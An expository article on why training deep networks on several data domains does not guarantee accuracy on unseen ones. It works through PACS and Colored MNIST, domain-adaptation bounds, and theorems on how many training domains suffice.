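# Why training on several data domains does not guarantee accuracy on unseen domains in deep networks

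## The problem and the terms needed to state it

In *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested whether a neural network trained to recognise seven categories (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people) in photographs, paintings and cartoons could also recognise them in sketches, a style absent from its training data. They built PACS, a dataset of 9,991 images, for the test. A standard network, with no special method for handling a new style, named 54% of the sketches correctly.

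Domain generalization is the task of learning, from several sources of data, a model that works on a source not used in training. The task arises wherever nobody can collect data from every place the model will be used. For example, a developer may have scans from a few hospitals and want to sell the model to all the others. Varied training data sometimes solves the problem, but the model often loses a good part of its accuracy on the new source. People hope variety will be enough because a network that accurately classifies photographs, paintings and cartoons has presumably learned features that don't depend on style.

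How much accuracy a network loses on an unseen style depends on its design. Li and colleagues used AlexNet, a design from 2012. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, repeated the test with ResNet-50, a deeper and more recent design. It reached 79.1% accuracy when sketches were the unseen style and 97.8% when photographs were, so difficulty varied widely between styles. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, a survey of models that label every pixel of an image, found that pretraining on very large datasets also has a significant influence on results.

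### Domains and pooled training

A domain is a source or condition of data collection, treated as one probability distribution over inputs and labels. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its label. The term is broad. *WILDS* (2020), by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, brings together ten datasets with the kinds of shift that occur in practice, and their domains include 5 hospitals, 323 wildlife cameras and 8,421 code repositories.

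A training domain supplies labelled training data. An unseen domain supplies none, and the model meets it only at test time. (If every test domain also appears in training and only the proportions change, Koh and colleagues speak of subpopulation shift, which is a different problem with different remedies.)

The ordinary way to train on several domains is to merge their data and minimise the average loss. This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, also called pooled training. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, define it by an average within each domain, followed by an average over the domains:

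$$L_i(f) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} \ell\big(f(x_{ik}),\, y_{ik}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{L_1(f) + \dots + L_N(f)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training domains, $n_i$ is the number of examples from domain $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example, which grows as the prediction $f(x_{ik})$ gets worse. $L_i(f)$ is the average loss on domain $i$, and the goal of training is to find the predictor $\hat f$ with the lowest mean of these averages. The predictor $f$ receives only $x$, without a domain label.

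This formula weights each domain equally, whatever its size, while a plain average over all examples would give larger domains more weight. PACS has 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, according to *Fuse and Attend* (2022). With photographs left out, sketches make up 47% of the remaining images but get a weight of one third under the formula. Both averages give the photographs zero weight.

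### Why the usual guarantee stops at the training domains

Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which a model that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. Its standard results assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2013) points out that this assumption fails in many applications.

When a fixed predictor is tested on $n$ independent examples, each example is a random draw from its successes and failures, so the measured error rate approaches the true error rate as $n$ grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean, the two rates are within 1.4 percentage points of each other with 95% probability for 10,000 examples. A predictor chosen by training needs a wider margin because the choice depended on the data, but the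 same reasoning applies.

The "true" error rate in this argument is the rate under the distribution that produced the examples. With pooled training, that distribution is the mixture of the training domains, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i$. A million more photographs, paintings and cartoons would let us estimate the error on those domains very precisely, but the guarantee would still allow any error on sketches from 0 to 100%.

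Theorists can bound the error on a second domain, at the price of extra terms. A well-known family of bounds, which *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) covers, has roughly this shape:

$$\text{error on new domain} \;\le\; \text{error on training domain} + \text{divergence} + \text{joint error}$$

The divergence compares how much pairs of classifiers disagree on one domain with how much they disagree on the other. The joint error is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on both domains. If it is large, no classifier does well on both, so training on the first domain cannot produce one. Estimating the divergence requires inputs from the new domain, and estimating the joint error usually requires some labels from it too, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out. Someone with no data from the new domain has to assume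 that both terms are small.

Domain generalization differs from domain adaptation, a neighbouring task with a similar name, in the data available during training. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has unlabelled examples from the test domain. For the sketch problem, these would be unlabelled sketches, which the developer could use to adjust the network to the ways their lines and shading differ from those of the photographs. In domain generalization, the developer has no examples from the test domain. The objectives also differ. Zhu and colleagues describe adaptation as minimising the error on one particular test domain, and generalization as minimising the expected error on a new domain drawn at random.

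To treat domains as drawn at random, researchers usually assume a meta-distribution, which is a probability distribution over domains that both the training domains and the unseen ones come from. The ordinary reasoning about random samples then applies to domains instead of individual examples. If a dataset has thousands of images in three styles, it therefore provides a sample of only three domains for predicting how well a network will do on a fourth style.

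### What changes from one domain to the next

Covariate shift and posterior drift are two kinds of change between domains, and they call for different expectations about accuracy on an unseen domain. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. Photographs and sketches of horses look very different, but a given picture of a horse would be labelled "horse" in either collection. Under posterior drift, the probability of the label changes for the same input. Zhu and colleagues give the example of sentences labelled by different annotators, where one person marks a remark as offensive and another does not. Similarly, customers with the same opinion of a product might rate it differently, one giving it four stars and another three.

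Under covariate shift, a single rule can be correct on every domain, and a network that fails on a new domain has not found it. Under posterior drift, no such rule exists for a predictor that sees only the input. Any answer it gives about the disputed remark will be wrong for one of the two annotators, and more data from both will not help. Zhu and colleagues hold that the standard image datasets in this field show covariate shift, and that a single classifier could do well on every domain. The failures on sketches are more puzzling if such a classifier exists.

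Features, the properties of an input that a network uses, are part of the explanation. Suppose nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and the cows in a new collection stand on a beach. The probability of "cow" given the whole image is the same in both collections, but the probability of "cow" given a green background is high in the first and low in the second. So a shift can be a pure covariate shift for whole images and still change how one feature relates to the label.

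A domain-specific signal, or spurious feature, is a feature whose relation to the label holds in some domains but changes or vanishes in others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz name surface texture and the background behind an object as typical examples that networks learn. A stable signal, or invariant feature, has the same relation to the label in every domain considered. In images of cows, the outline of the body is more likely to be a stable signal than the grass.

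Whether a signal counts as stable depends on which domains are considered. Grey skin is a good sign of an elephant in photographs, most paintings and many cartoons, so it could seem stable across those three domains, but a line sketch has no grey skin. Comparing the training domains can reveal that a signal is unreliable if it varies among them, as grass does when some of the training cows are on beaches, but not if it holds in all of them and fails only in a new domain. This is the basic reason why training on several domains doesn't guarantee accuracy on an unseen one. How often networks actually rely on such signals has to be determined by experiment.

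### Measuring the loss, and how the measurement can mislead

The out-of-distribution gap is the accuracy on fresh data from the training domains minus the accuracy on an unseen domain. Researchers usually measure accuracy on unseen domains with a leave-one-domain-out test: they train on all but one of a dataset's domains, test on the one left out, and repeat until each domain has been left out once. For example, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets aside 20% of each training domain, keeps the version of the network that scores best on those portions, and uses no data from the test domain for training, tuning or choosing between versions. The score for the dataset is the mean accuracy over the left-out domains.

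The gap has a flaw as a measure of what the change of domain costs, because its two accuracies come from different test data. The unseen domain may simply be harder. A made-up example with three accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons | New photographs, paintings, cartoons | 95% |
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons | Sketches | 70% |
| Sketches | Other sketches | 80% |

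The gap is 25 points. But a model trained on sketches also falls 15 points short of 95%, presumably because sketches leave out detail that would help anyone tell a horse from a dog. Only the remaining 10 points are due to not having trained on sketches. The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, which use the same test data.

The third row is hard to obtain, since the sketch model should have about as many training images as the pooled one. Koh and colleagues worked around this on a dataset of wheat field images, in which the model has to find individual heads of wheat. A model trained on European fields scored 77.1% on new images from the training regions and 51.2% on fields elsewhere, a gap of 25.9 points. They then replaced some of the training images with half of the images from the unseen fields, keeping the total the same, and tested on the other half. Accuracy there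 was 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained on Europe alone. The difference on the same test images was therefore 13.7 points, about half of the original gap. The shift may lower accuracy by somewhat more than this, because the mixed model had to fit both sets of regions and might have done better on the new fields if it had trained only on them.

Results varied widely around the average. At one Canadian site, accuracy was 78.3% with local images in the training data and 77.1% without them. In one of the American sessions, leaving out local images reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 48.9%. In another, where leaves hid some of the wheat heads and the photographs had strong contrast, accuracy was only 34.7% even with local images, and 16.0% without them.

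A difference in accuracy between domains can arise entirely because one is harder to predict. Koh and colleagues also used records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy varied widely by location and by race, but training models specifically on the worst-scoring groups did not reduce the disparities. They attributed the disparities to noisier data for those groups, possibly caused by biased policing.

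An unseen domain can also be easier than expected because the network was pretrained on similar data. Most image networks in these tests are pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, before they are trained on the training domains. *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021) attributes the high scores of pooled training on the "unseen" photographs of PACS to their similarity to ImageNet. In such cases, the test underestimates the error on a domain that differs from all the data used in pretraining and training.

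A fairer measure of the loss on PACS than the raw gap is the drop from training inside the test domain to pooled training on the other domains. In 2017, Li and colleagues found that this drop averaged 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS, an older dataset whose four domains are all collections of photographs. So the loss was real, and it was about twice as large where the domains differed more. Both figures are for AlexNet. Later networks score higher, but their scores alone don't show how much of the drop has gone, because a better network would also raise accuracy when trained inside the test domain.

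### Where the task comes from

*Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) posed the problem for flow cytometry, a technique that measures physical and chemical properties of individual blood cells. Before a diagnosis, a specialist has to pick out the relevant cells by hand, such as lymphocytes when testing for leukaemia. Every patient's cells follow a slightly different distribution, so each patient is a domain, and the aim was to label a new patient's cells using the hand-labelled records of earlier ones. The paper used data from 35 people, 10 for training and 25 for testing. A classifier trained on the pooled data mislabelled 1.41% of held-out cells from the training patients and 2.32% of cells from new patients. The error rate rose by about two thirds but by less than one percentage point, which shows that domains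 can be similar enough for pooling to work well.

Their method used the new patient's unlabelled cells as well as the cell to classify, so that the rule could adjust to the patient. It reduced the error on new patients only slightly, to 2.29%. Most later work instead uses a predictor that takes only the single input. The name "domain generalization" came later, from a different paper, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026). Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) use it in their journal article.

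There are several kinds of evidence on how much training on multiple domains helps with a new one. Small calculations show how the best predictor on pooled data can go wrong elsewhere, and theorems give the number of domains that is enough under stated assumptions. In some laboratory experiments, researchers plant known signals in the data to see which ones networks learn. In others, they add training domains and measure accuracy on a new one. Benchmarks such as DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, hold out a whole domain. Hospital records also provide evidence, since models from some sites have failed at others. The most recent studies test models pretrained on data so large and varied that it is hard to be sure any domain is unseen.

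## A calculation: how the best predictor on pooled data can fail elsewhere

A network might rely on a domain-specific signal because it had too few examples or because training stopped too early. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset on which pooled training fails even without these problems. The dataset's probabilities are known, so we can work out by hand the best predictor that pooled training could find. This predictor is right 85% of the time on the training domains and 10% of the time on the test domain.

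MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in shades of grey. Arjovsky and colleagues gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped each label with a probability of 25% to get the final label, which the network has to predict. They coloured the images by this final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but deliberately used the wrong colour for some of them. The domains differ only in the share of images with the wrong colour, which is 20% and 10% in the two training domains and 90% in the test domain.

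The digit's shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, so it is a stable signal. Colour is a domain-specific signal because it agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.

### The best rule for the pooled images

Suppose the two training domains are the same size, so that colour agrees with the label for 85% of the pooled images. The errors in shape and colour are independent, so multiplying their rates gives the share of images in each of four groups:

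| | Pooled training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape both right | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Colour right, shape wrong | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Shape right, colour wrong | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Both wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% |

When colour and shape point to the same label in training, that label is right 94% of the time, and the best rule chooses it. When they conflict, the probability that colour is right is

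$$\frac{0.2125}{0.2125 + 0.1125} \approx 65\%.$$

The best rule follows colour whenever colour and shape conflict, so it ignores shape. It scores 85% on the training domains and 10% on the test domain, while a rule that followed shape would score 75% on all of them.

More images from the same two domains wouldn't change the result, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities, which are the most a network could learn from unlimited data. A larger network wouldn't help either, because no function of shape and colour is more accurate on the pooled data.

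The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained came close to this result. Over ten runs, pooled training averaged 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. No rule can exceed 85% on fresh images from the training domains, so the networks had presumably memorised some of the training labels. A rule that followed shape in about one in nine conflicts between shape and colour would score 17.1% on the test domain. A network that saw only grey images reached 73.0% there, so the shapes were not too hard to learn. IRM, the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, reached 66.9% with the colours visible.

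This failure depends on the flipped labels. If Arjovsky and colleagues had flipped fewer than 15% of them, shape would have been more accurate than colour on the pooled images, and the best pooled rule would have used shape. They discuss the extreme case, in which some predictor makes no errors in any domain. It then makes sense to look for zero training error, though finding that predictor may take data from many domains. Pictures of horses and guitars are close to this case, because the object's outline nearly always determines the label. So the calculation doesn't by itself explain the failures on sketches. It fits better where the stable signal is weak, as it might be when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

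A domain-specific signal can also be far more accurate in training than a stable one. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with a regression problem, in which they generate three quantities in order:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The stable rule predicts $Y = X_1$, and its mean squared error equals $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. But $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with a little noise, so pooled training gives it nearly all the weight. With equal amounts of data from each domain, the best linear rule is $\frac{1}{16}X_1 + \frac{15}{16}X_2$, and its mean squared error is below 1 in both. In a new domain where $X_2$ is fixed at one million, the pooled rule misses by more than 900,000, while the stable rule is as accurate as before.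 A developer who looked only at training error would have no reason to drop $X_2$, since dropping it makes that error more than ten times larger.

### Why worst-domain training makes the same choice

Worst-domain training minimises the loss on the worst training domain instead of the average. On Colored MNIST, it also produces a predictor that follows colour, the unstable signal. Following colour gives 90% and 80% accuracy on the two training domains, so its worst result is 80%, while following shape gives 75% on both. No rule has a worst result above 80%, because that is the highest accuracy possible on the domain with more wrong colours.

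Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under some technical conditions, the solution of worst-domain training is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the domain losses (a point where small changes to the predictor make no first-order difference). Worst-domain training therefore amounts to choosing new weights for the training domains. Any weighted average of 80% and 90% is above 75%, so no choice of weights makes shape the better rule.

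The only evidence in the training data that colour is unstable is the difference between the rates in the two domains, 80% and 90%. Pooling removes this evidence because it merges the domains into one set with a rate of 85%. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that MNIST lost information in the same way. Its digits came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers.

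Even a developer who kept the domains apart would learn only that the reliability of colour varies. The next domain might have a rate of 85%, and then colour would be 10 points more accurate than shape. Suppose a share $r$ of new domains resembles the test domain and the rest resemble the training domains. The average accuracy of following colour is then

$$85(1 - r) + 10r = 85 - 75r \text{ percent},$$

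which is below 75% only if $r$ is more than about 13%. If reversed domains are rarer than that, giving up colour lowers the average accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues instead aim for the lowest error on the worst domain that could occur, and by that standard a single reversed domain is enough to rule colour out. The case against the pooled rule therefore depends partly on how much a rare but very large failure matters.

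### Which domains are added matters more than how many

Suppose we add a third training domain of the same size, in which colour agrees with the label $a$ percent of the time. Following colour is still better on the pooled data if

$$\frac{90 + 80 + a}{3} > 75, \quad \text{that is, if } a > 55.$$

Adding a third domain with a rate of 85%, or even a hundred such domains, would leave the best rule unchanged. Adding a single domain with random colours ($a = 50$) would make shape the better rule.

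Adding training domains can make accuracy on the test domain worse. Suppose colour is right 10% of the time in one training domain and 85% of the time in each of the others. With six of the others, colour agrees with the label for 74.3% of the pooled images, and the best rule uses shape. Adding a seventh raises the agreement to 75.6%, so the best rule uses colour again. Accuracy on the test domain would then fall from 75% to 10%, although colour is as reliable in the seventh domain as in the previous six.

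Worst-domain training has an advantage because it switches to shape as soon as the rate in any one training domain falls below 75%, however many ordinary domains there are. But it still needs at least one training domain in which colour is less reliable than shape.

### What a bound can say about the new domain

The bound outlined earlier, with its divergence and joint error, applies to this problem too. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a standard version. Let $S$ be the training distribution, $T$ the new domain, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ the error rates of a classifier $h$ on each. For every $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers,

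$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \Delta + \lambda$$

$$\Delta = \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\Pr_S[h \ne h'] - \Pr_T[h \ne h']\big|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

The divergence $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two domains in how often two classifiers disagree, and $\lambda$ is the joint error. Ben-David and colleagues define their divergence as twice $\Delta$, halve it in the bound, and add a term for estimating it from a finite sample.

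To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that reaches $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong on the new domain, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. The rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree is at most $\Delta$ higher on the new domain than on the training data. On the training data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

In Colored MNIST we can calculate every term, because we know the probabilities in the test domain. Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain all rules that use only colour and shape. The rule that follows colour has a training error of 15%. Colour and shape conflict in 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the test images, and no pair of rules has a disagreement rate that changes more, so $\Delta$ is 37.5%. The rule that follows shape has the lowest joint error, 25% on each domain, so $\lambda$ is 50%. The bound on the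 colour rule's test error is 15% + 37.5% + 50% = 102.5%. Its true test error is 90%, so the bound holds, but it is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

The bound doesn't help to choose between colour and shape either. $\Delta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every classifier in the class, so the bounds differ only in training error. The bound for shape is 112.5%, which is higher than the bound for colour, so anyone who chose the classifier with the lowest bound would choose colour, although shape is much more accurate on the test domain.

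Training data alone is not enough to estimate $\Delta$ or $\lambda$. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the inputs of the two domains apart. The more errors it makes, the smaller the estimate. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new domain, and they observe that anyone with enough of those labels would not need to adapt a classifier from another domain. In their experiments on product reviews, they assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible. Even so, for classifiers trained on reviews of books or DVDs and tested on reviews of clothing, the estimated distance between the domains was well above one half.

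A developer who measures both terms between the training domains and expects similar values for a new domain would be badly misled in Colored MNIST. Colour and shape conflict in 35% of the images in one training domain and 30% in the other, so the divergence between them is only 5%. Following colour gives the lowest joint error, 30%.

Ben-David and colleagues also extend their bound to several training domains, each with its own weight. This bound can be much tighter if a mixture of the training domains resembles the new domain better than any one of them does. But every mixture of the two training domains here has a colour rate between 80% and 90%, so even the best weights only lower the divergence from the test domain from 37.5% to 35%.

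### When pooling is enough

According to Zhu and colleagues, a predictor loses nothing by ignoring the domain if a single classifier is the best possible one in every domain. They call such a classifier a universal Bayes classifier, since a Bayes classifier picks the most probable label for each input. The first version of their paper, *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs*, put the contrast in terms of covariate shift, which guarantees the condition. The condition can also hold without covariate shift, because the probabilities of an input's labels may change between domains as long as its most probable label stays the same.

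The two training domains of Colored MNIST satisfy this condition. When colour and shape conflict, colour is right 57% of the time in one domain and 75% of the time in the other, so following colour is the best choice in both. In the test domain, colour is right in under 4% of conflicts, and the best rule is to choose the opposite of what colour suggests, which is right for 90% of all test images. So the condition can hold across the training domains but fail when the unseen domain is included.

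Even if a universal Bayes classifier exists, the training data may not be enough to find it. Zhu and colleagues describe two domains in which each input is a single number. In the first, inputs lie between 0 and 2, and the label is positive above 1. In the second, inputs lie between 4 and 6, and the label is positive above 5. They use this example to show that knowing the domain can help a model too simple to fit both domains without it. But someone who had data only from the first domain might reasonably label everything above 1 positive, which would be correct for only half of the inputs in the second. Zhu and colleagues compare the two ranges to image styles, which don't overlap either. Under their condition, the best pooled rule over all domains is good enough, but a sample of three styles may not determine that rule.

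When the best answer changes with the domain, Zhu and colleagues add information about the domain to the input. Their method, domain-informed ERM, minimises the same average loss as pooled training but uses a predictor $f(x, m)$ instead of $f(x)$. Here $m$ is a description of the domain, such as an annotator's age and background or the words "a pencil sketch", that is also available at test time.

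They also prove a minimum for the improvement. Suppose that, given $x$ and $m$, the most probable label is always at least $\gamma$ more probable than the next one, and that two randomly drawn descriptions give the same input different most probable labels with probability at least $\epsilon$. Then the lowest achievable error falls by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. The one half is there because a pooled predictor gives the same answer under both descriptions, so when their most probable labels differ, it can match at most one. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, for example, the error would fall by at least 6 percentage points.

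Zhu and colleagues tested the method on two language tasks and on PACS. For PACS, they trained only a linear classifier on top of image networks pretrained on very large datasets, including networks from the CLIP and DINOv2 families.

| Task | Information about the domain | Pooled training | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment labels from different annotators | Personal details of the annotator | 49.1% | 90.5% |
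| Star ratings from different Amazon reviewers | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| PACS, small DINOv2 network | Name of the style | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| PACS, large DINOv2 network | Name of the style | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| PACS, large CLIP network | Name of the style | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The gain on the annotator task is large. Four or five people labelled each sentence on a five-point scale, with about 40% disagreement. Worst-domain training reached 49.1% and IRM 48.1%, so neither improved on pooling. When Zhu and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained a linear classifier on top, adding the annotator's details raised accuracy by less than one point. With a small neural network on top, adding them raised accuracy from 55.1% to 78.5%. This is probably because a linear classifier can only add a score for the person to a score for the sentence, while a neural network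 can learn that different people read the same sentence differently.

But it isn't clear how much of this gain would carry over to new annotators. Zhu and colleagues state that the Amazon reviewers in one test set are unseen, but they don't say this about the 878 annotators in the other. Each annotator's description has twelve items, including age, income, politics and where the person grew up, which could be enough to identify many individuals. The model may therefore have partly learned the habits of particular people who also appear in the test.

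On PACS, the gains mostly shrink as the networks get larger, which fits the theory. If one classifier is best for every style, the style's name can help only a model too limited to represent that classifier. Some gains are still large, though. With a mid-sized network from the newer DINOv3 family, accuracy on unseen photographs rose from 79.6% to 90.8%.

The Amazon task is the best test of posterior drift on new domains, with 1,252 reviewers in training and 1,334 others in the test. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points, and accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. Both gains are small, especially since average accuracy under pooled training varied by about 1.1 points between runs. One possible reason is that the 20 extra reviews came without their star ratings, so the model had information about how a person writes but not about how many stars they usually give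 for the same opinion.

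## Theorems on how many domains would be enough

On Colored MNIST, adding one training domain with random colours changes the best pooled rule, while adding a hundred ordinary domains does not. Developers usually can't tell in advance which domains will be informative. But if the training domains are a random sample from a meta-distribution, informative ones should appear eventually. Theorists have worked out how many domains this takes under various assumptions. In the formulas below, $E$ is the number of training domains.

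### Each domain counts once

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound that applies to every training method. They compare the classifier that a method produces with the best possible classifier for the mixture of all domains in the meta-distribution. The difference between the two error rates on that mixture is the excess error. For any method, they show, the expected excess error on the worst meta-distribution is at least

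$$c \cdot \min\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\; \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of distinct inputs, and $c$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The number $h$, between 0 and 1, is a minimum level of agreement between domains. If an input has the label 1 in a share $p$ of the domains, then $|2p - 1|$ must be at least $h$. With $h = 1$ all domains agree on every label, and with $h = 0$ they may split evenly.

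The bound holds if $V \ge m$ and $E \ge V$, where $V$ is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. For example, classifiers that label points on a line positive if they are above a cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off makes the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative.

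Wang and colleagues prove the bound for unlimited data in every training domain, and having less data only makes the problem harder. Suppose the domains are hospitals, and an input's label is 1 at 55% of them and 0 at the other 45%, so the best single answer is 1. A million labelled copies of that input from one hospital establish only that hospital's label, so they count as one vote on the label at most hospitals. A majority vote among three random hospitals gives the wrong answer 43% of the time, and a vote among 101 is still wrong 16% of the time.

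A domain may also contain only a few of the $m$ inputs. In the extreme case, each domain contains just one, so $E$ domains provide $E$ labelled inputs, however many copies of each they hold. The formula has the same form as a classical lower bound that Massart and Nédélec proved in 2006 for learning from $E$ examples in a single domain. The result depends partly on incomplete coverage, because if every domain contained all $m$ inputs and $h$ were 1, one domain with unlimited data would be enough to determine every label, and the excess error would be zero.

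The number of domains needed depends strongly on how much the domains agree. With $m = 101$ and $c = 1$, reaching an excess error of 5% takes at least 2,000 domains if $h = 1$ and 40,000 if $h$ is close to zero. Halving the excess error takes twice as many domains if $h = 1$ and four times as many if $h$ is close to zero.

Wang and colleagues write that their theorem predicts the failure of future methods on datasets such as Colored MNIST, which has two training domains. This claim goes further than the theorem, which requires $E \ge V$. With two domains, the theorem covers only classes with a VC dimension of 2 or less, which could hardly read digits. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bound might be higher with fewer domains, but they don't prove it. The theorem and Colored MNIST also define success differently, because the best classifier for a mixture of domains would follow colour if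 reversed domains were rare enough.

### Counting the domains where a classifier fails

A classifier with a low average error across domains can still be useless in some of them. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, therefore set an error threshold $\tau$, such as 30%, and count a domain as a failure if the classifier's error there is higher. Their only assumption about how the domains are related is that at least one classifier in the class has an error somewhat below the threshold in every domain. They ask how many randomly drawn training domains a learner needs to fail on only a small share of new ones.

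Their answer depends on a new quantity, the domain shattering dimension. A class of classifiers shatters a set of domains if, however we divide the set into two groups, some classifier in the class does well on every domain in one group and badly on every domain in the other. In symbols, a class $\mathcal{F}$ shatters a set $S$ at threshold $\tau$ with margin $\alpha$ if for every subset $A \subseteq S$ there is an $f_A \in \mathcal{F}$ with

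$$\text{err}_D(f_A) < \tau - \alpha \;\text{ for every } D \in A, \qquad \text{err}_D(f_A) > \tau \;\text{ for every } D \in S \setminus A.$$

The domain shattering dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of domains that the class can shatter. It is a VC dimension in which domains replace inputs, and "low error" and "high error" replace the two labels.

With three hospitals, there are eight possible sets of hospitals where a classifier has acceptable error. A class that shatters the three hospitals contains a classifier for each set, including one that works at the first and third hospitals but not at the second. We then cannot infer from good results at two of the hospitals whether a classifier works at the third. If the domains are so alike that every classifier with acceptable error on one also has acceptable error on the others, $d$ is at most 1.

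The learner in their theorem uses worst-domain training, which they call min-max ERM. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of new domains on which the resulting classifier fails is at most

$$O\left(\frac{d \log^2 E + \log(1/\delta)}{E}\right),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ leaves out a constant factor. The theorem also requires enough data in each domain to estimate every classifier's error there closely.

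Some classifier has low error on all the training domains, so the classifier with the lowest worst error must too. The proof must then show that this result is unlikely to be luck. A particular classifier that fails on 10% of all domains passes three random domains 73% of the time, but it passes fifty only 0.5% of the time. The learner chooses from a large class, however, so the chance that at least one bad classifier passes can be higher. Dwork and colleagues use the shattering dimension to limit the effective size of the class. On any $2E$ domains, about $(2E)^{O(d \log E)}$ patterns of success and failure are enough to represent the whole class. With enough domains, the chance that a given bad classifier passes them all shrinks faster than this number grows.

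If the missing constant is assumed to be 1, $\delta$ is 5%, and the logarithms are natural, the formula gives 1.4 for three training domains, as in a test on PACS, even when $d = 1$. This guarantees nothing, because a share can't exceed 1. The result falls to 10% at about 400 domains for $d = 1$ and at about 8,000 for $d = 10$. The real constant could change these numbers considerably.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that no other method could do much better in general. In the meta-distribution they construct, most draws produce an easy domain on which every classifier in the class is right. The other draws produce one of $d$ rare domains. Each rare domain has two possible versions, only one of which exists in the meta-distribution, and no classifier does well on both. A learner that has not trained on a rare domain can only guess which version exists. To fail on at most a share $\gamma$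 of new domains, a learner needs at least $d/(16\gamma)$ training domains, which is $1.25d$ for $\gamma = 5\%$.

The upper and lower bounds nearly match, but the upper bound has an extra factor of $\log^2 E$. The lower bound also uses a threshold slightly stricter than $\tau$, and the proof requires adding a few domains to some families.

The domain shattering dimension $d$ is at most a constant times $V \log(1/\alpha)$, and some classes reach this limit. So a class with finite VC dimension, which is learnable in a single domain, is also learnable across domains, given enough of them. But $d$ can be much smaller than $V$. Suppose the domains fall into 20 groups, each with a central domain, and no classifier's error on a domain differs by more than $\alpha/2 $ from its error on the group's central domain. Then $d$ is at most 20, however large the class is. A very flexible class may therefore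 need only a few training domains if the domains don't vary much.

### Why the lowest average can be the wrong choice

Dwork and colleagues use worst-domain training because pooled training can fail by their standard. They illustrate this with a choice between two classifiers:

| | Error on half of the domains | Error on the other half | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady classifier | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
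| Uneven classifier | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Pooled training minimises the average error, so with plenty of data it picks the uneven classifier, which is no better than a coin toss on half of the domains. If an error above 35% counts as failure, the uneven classifier fails on half of all new domains and the steady one fails on none. Worst-domain training picks the steady classifier because its error on its worst domain is 30%, compared with 50% for the uneven one.

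More training domains make pooled training more likely to choose the uneven classifier. Pooled training picks the steady one only if more than 60% of the training domains come from the half where the uneven one does badly. This happens half the time with three random domains, but only about 3% of the time with 100. The extra domains improve the estimate of the average error, which is the wrong quantity for this goal.

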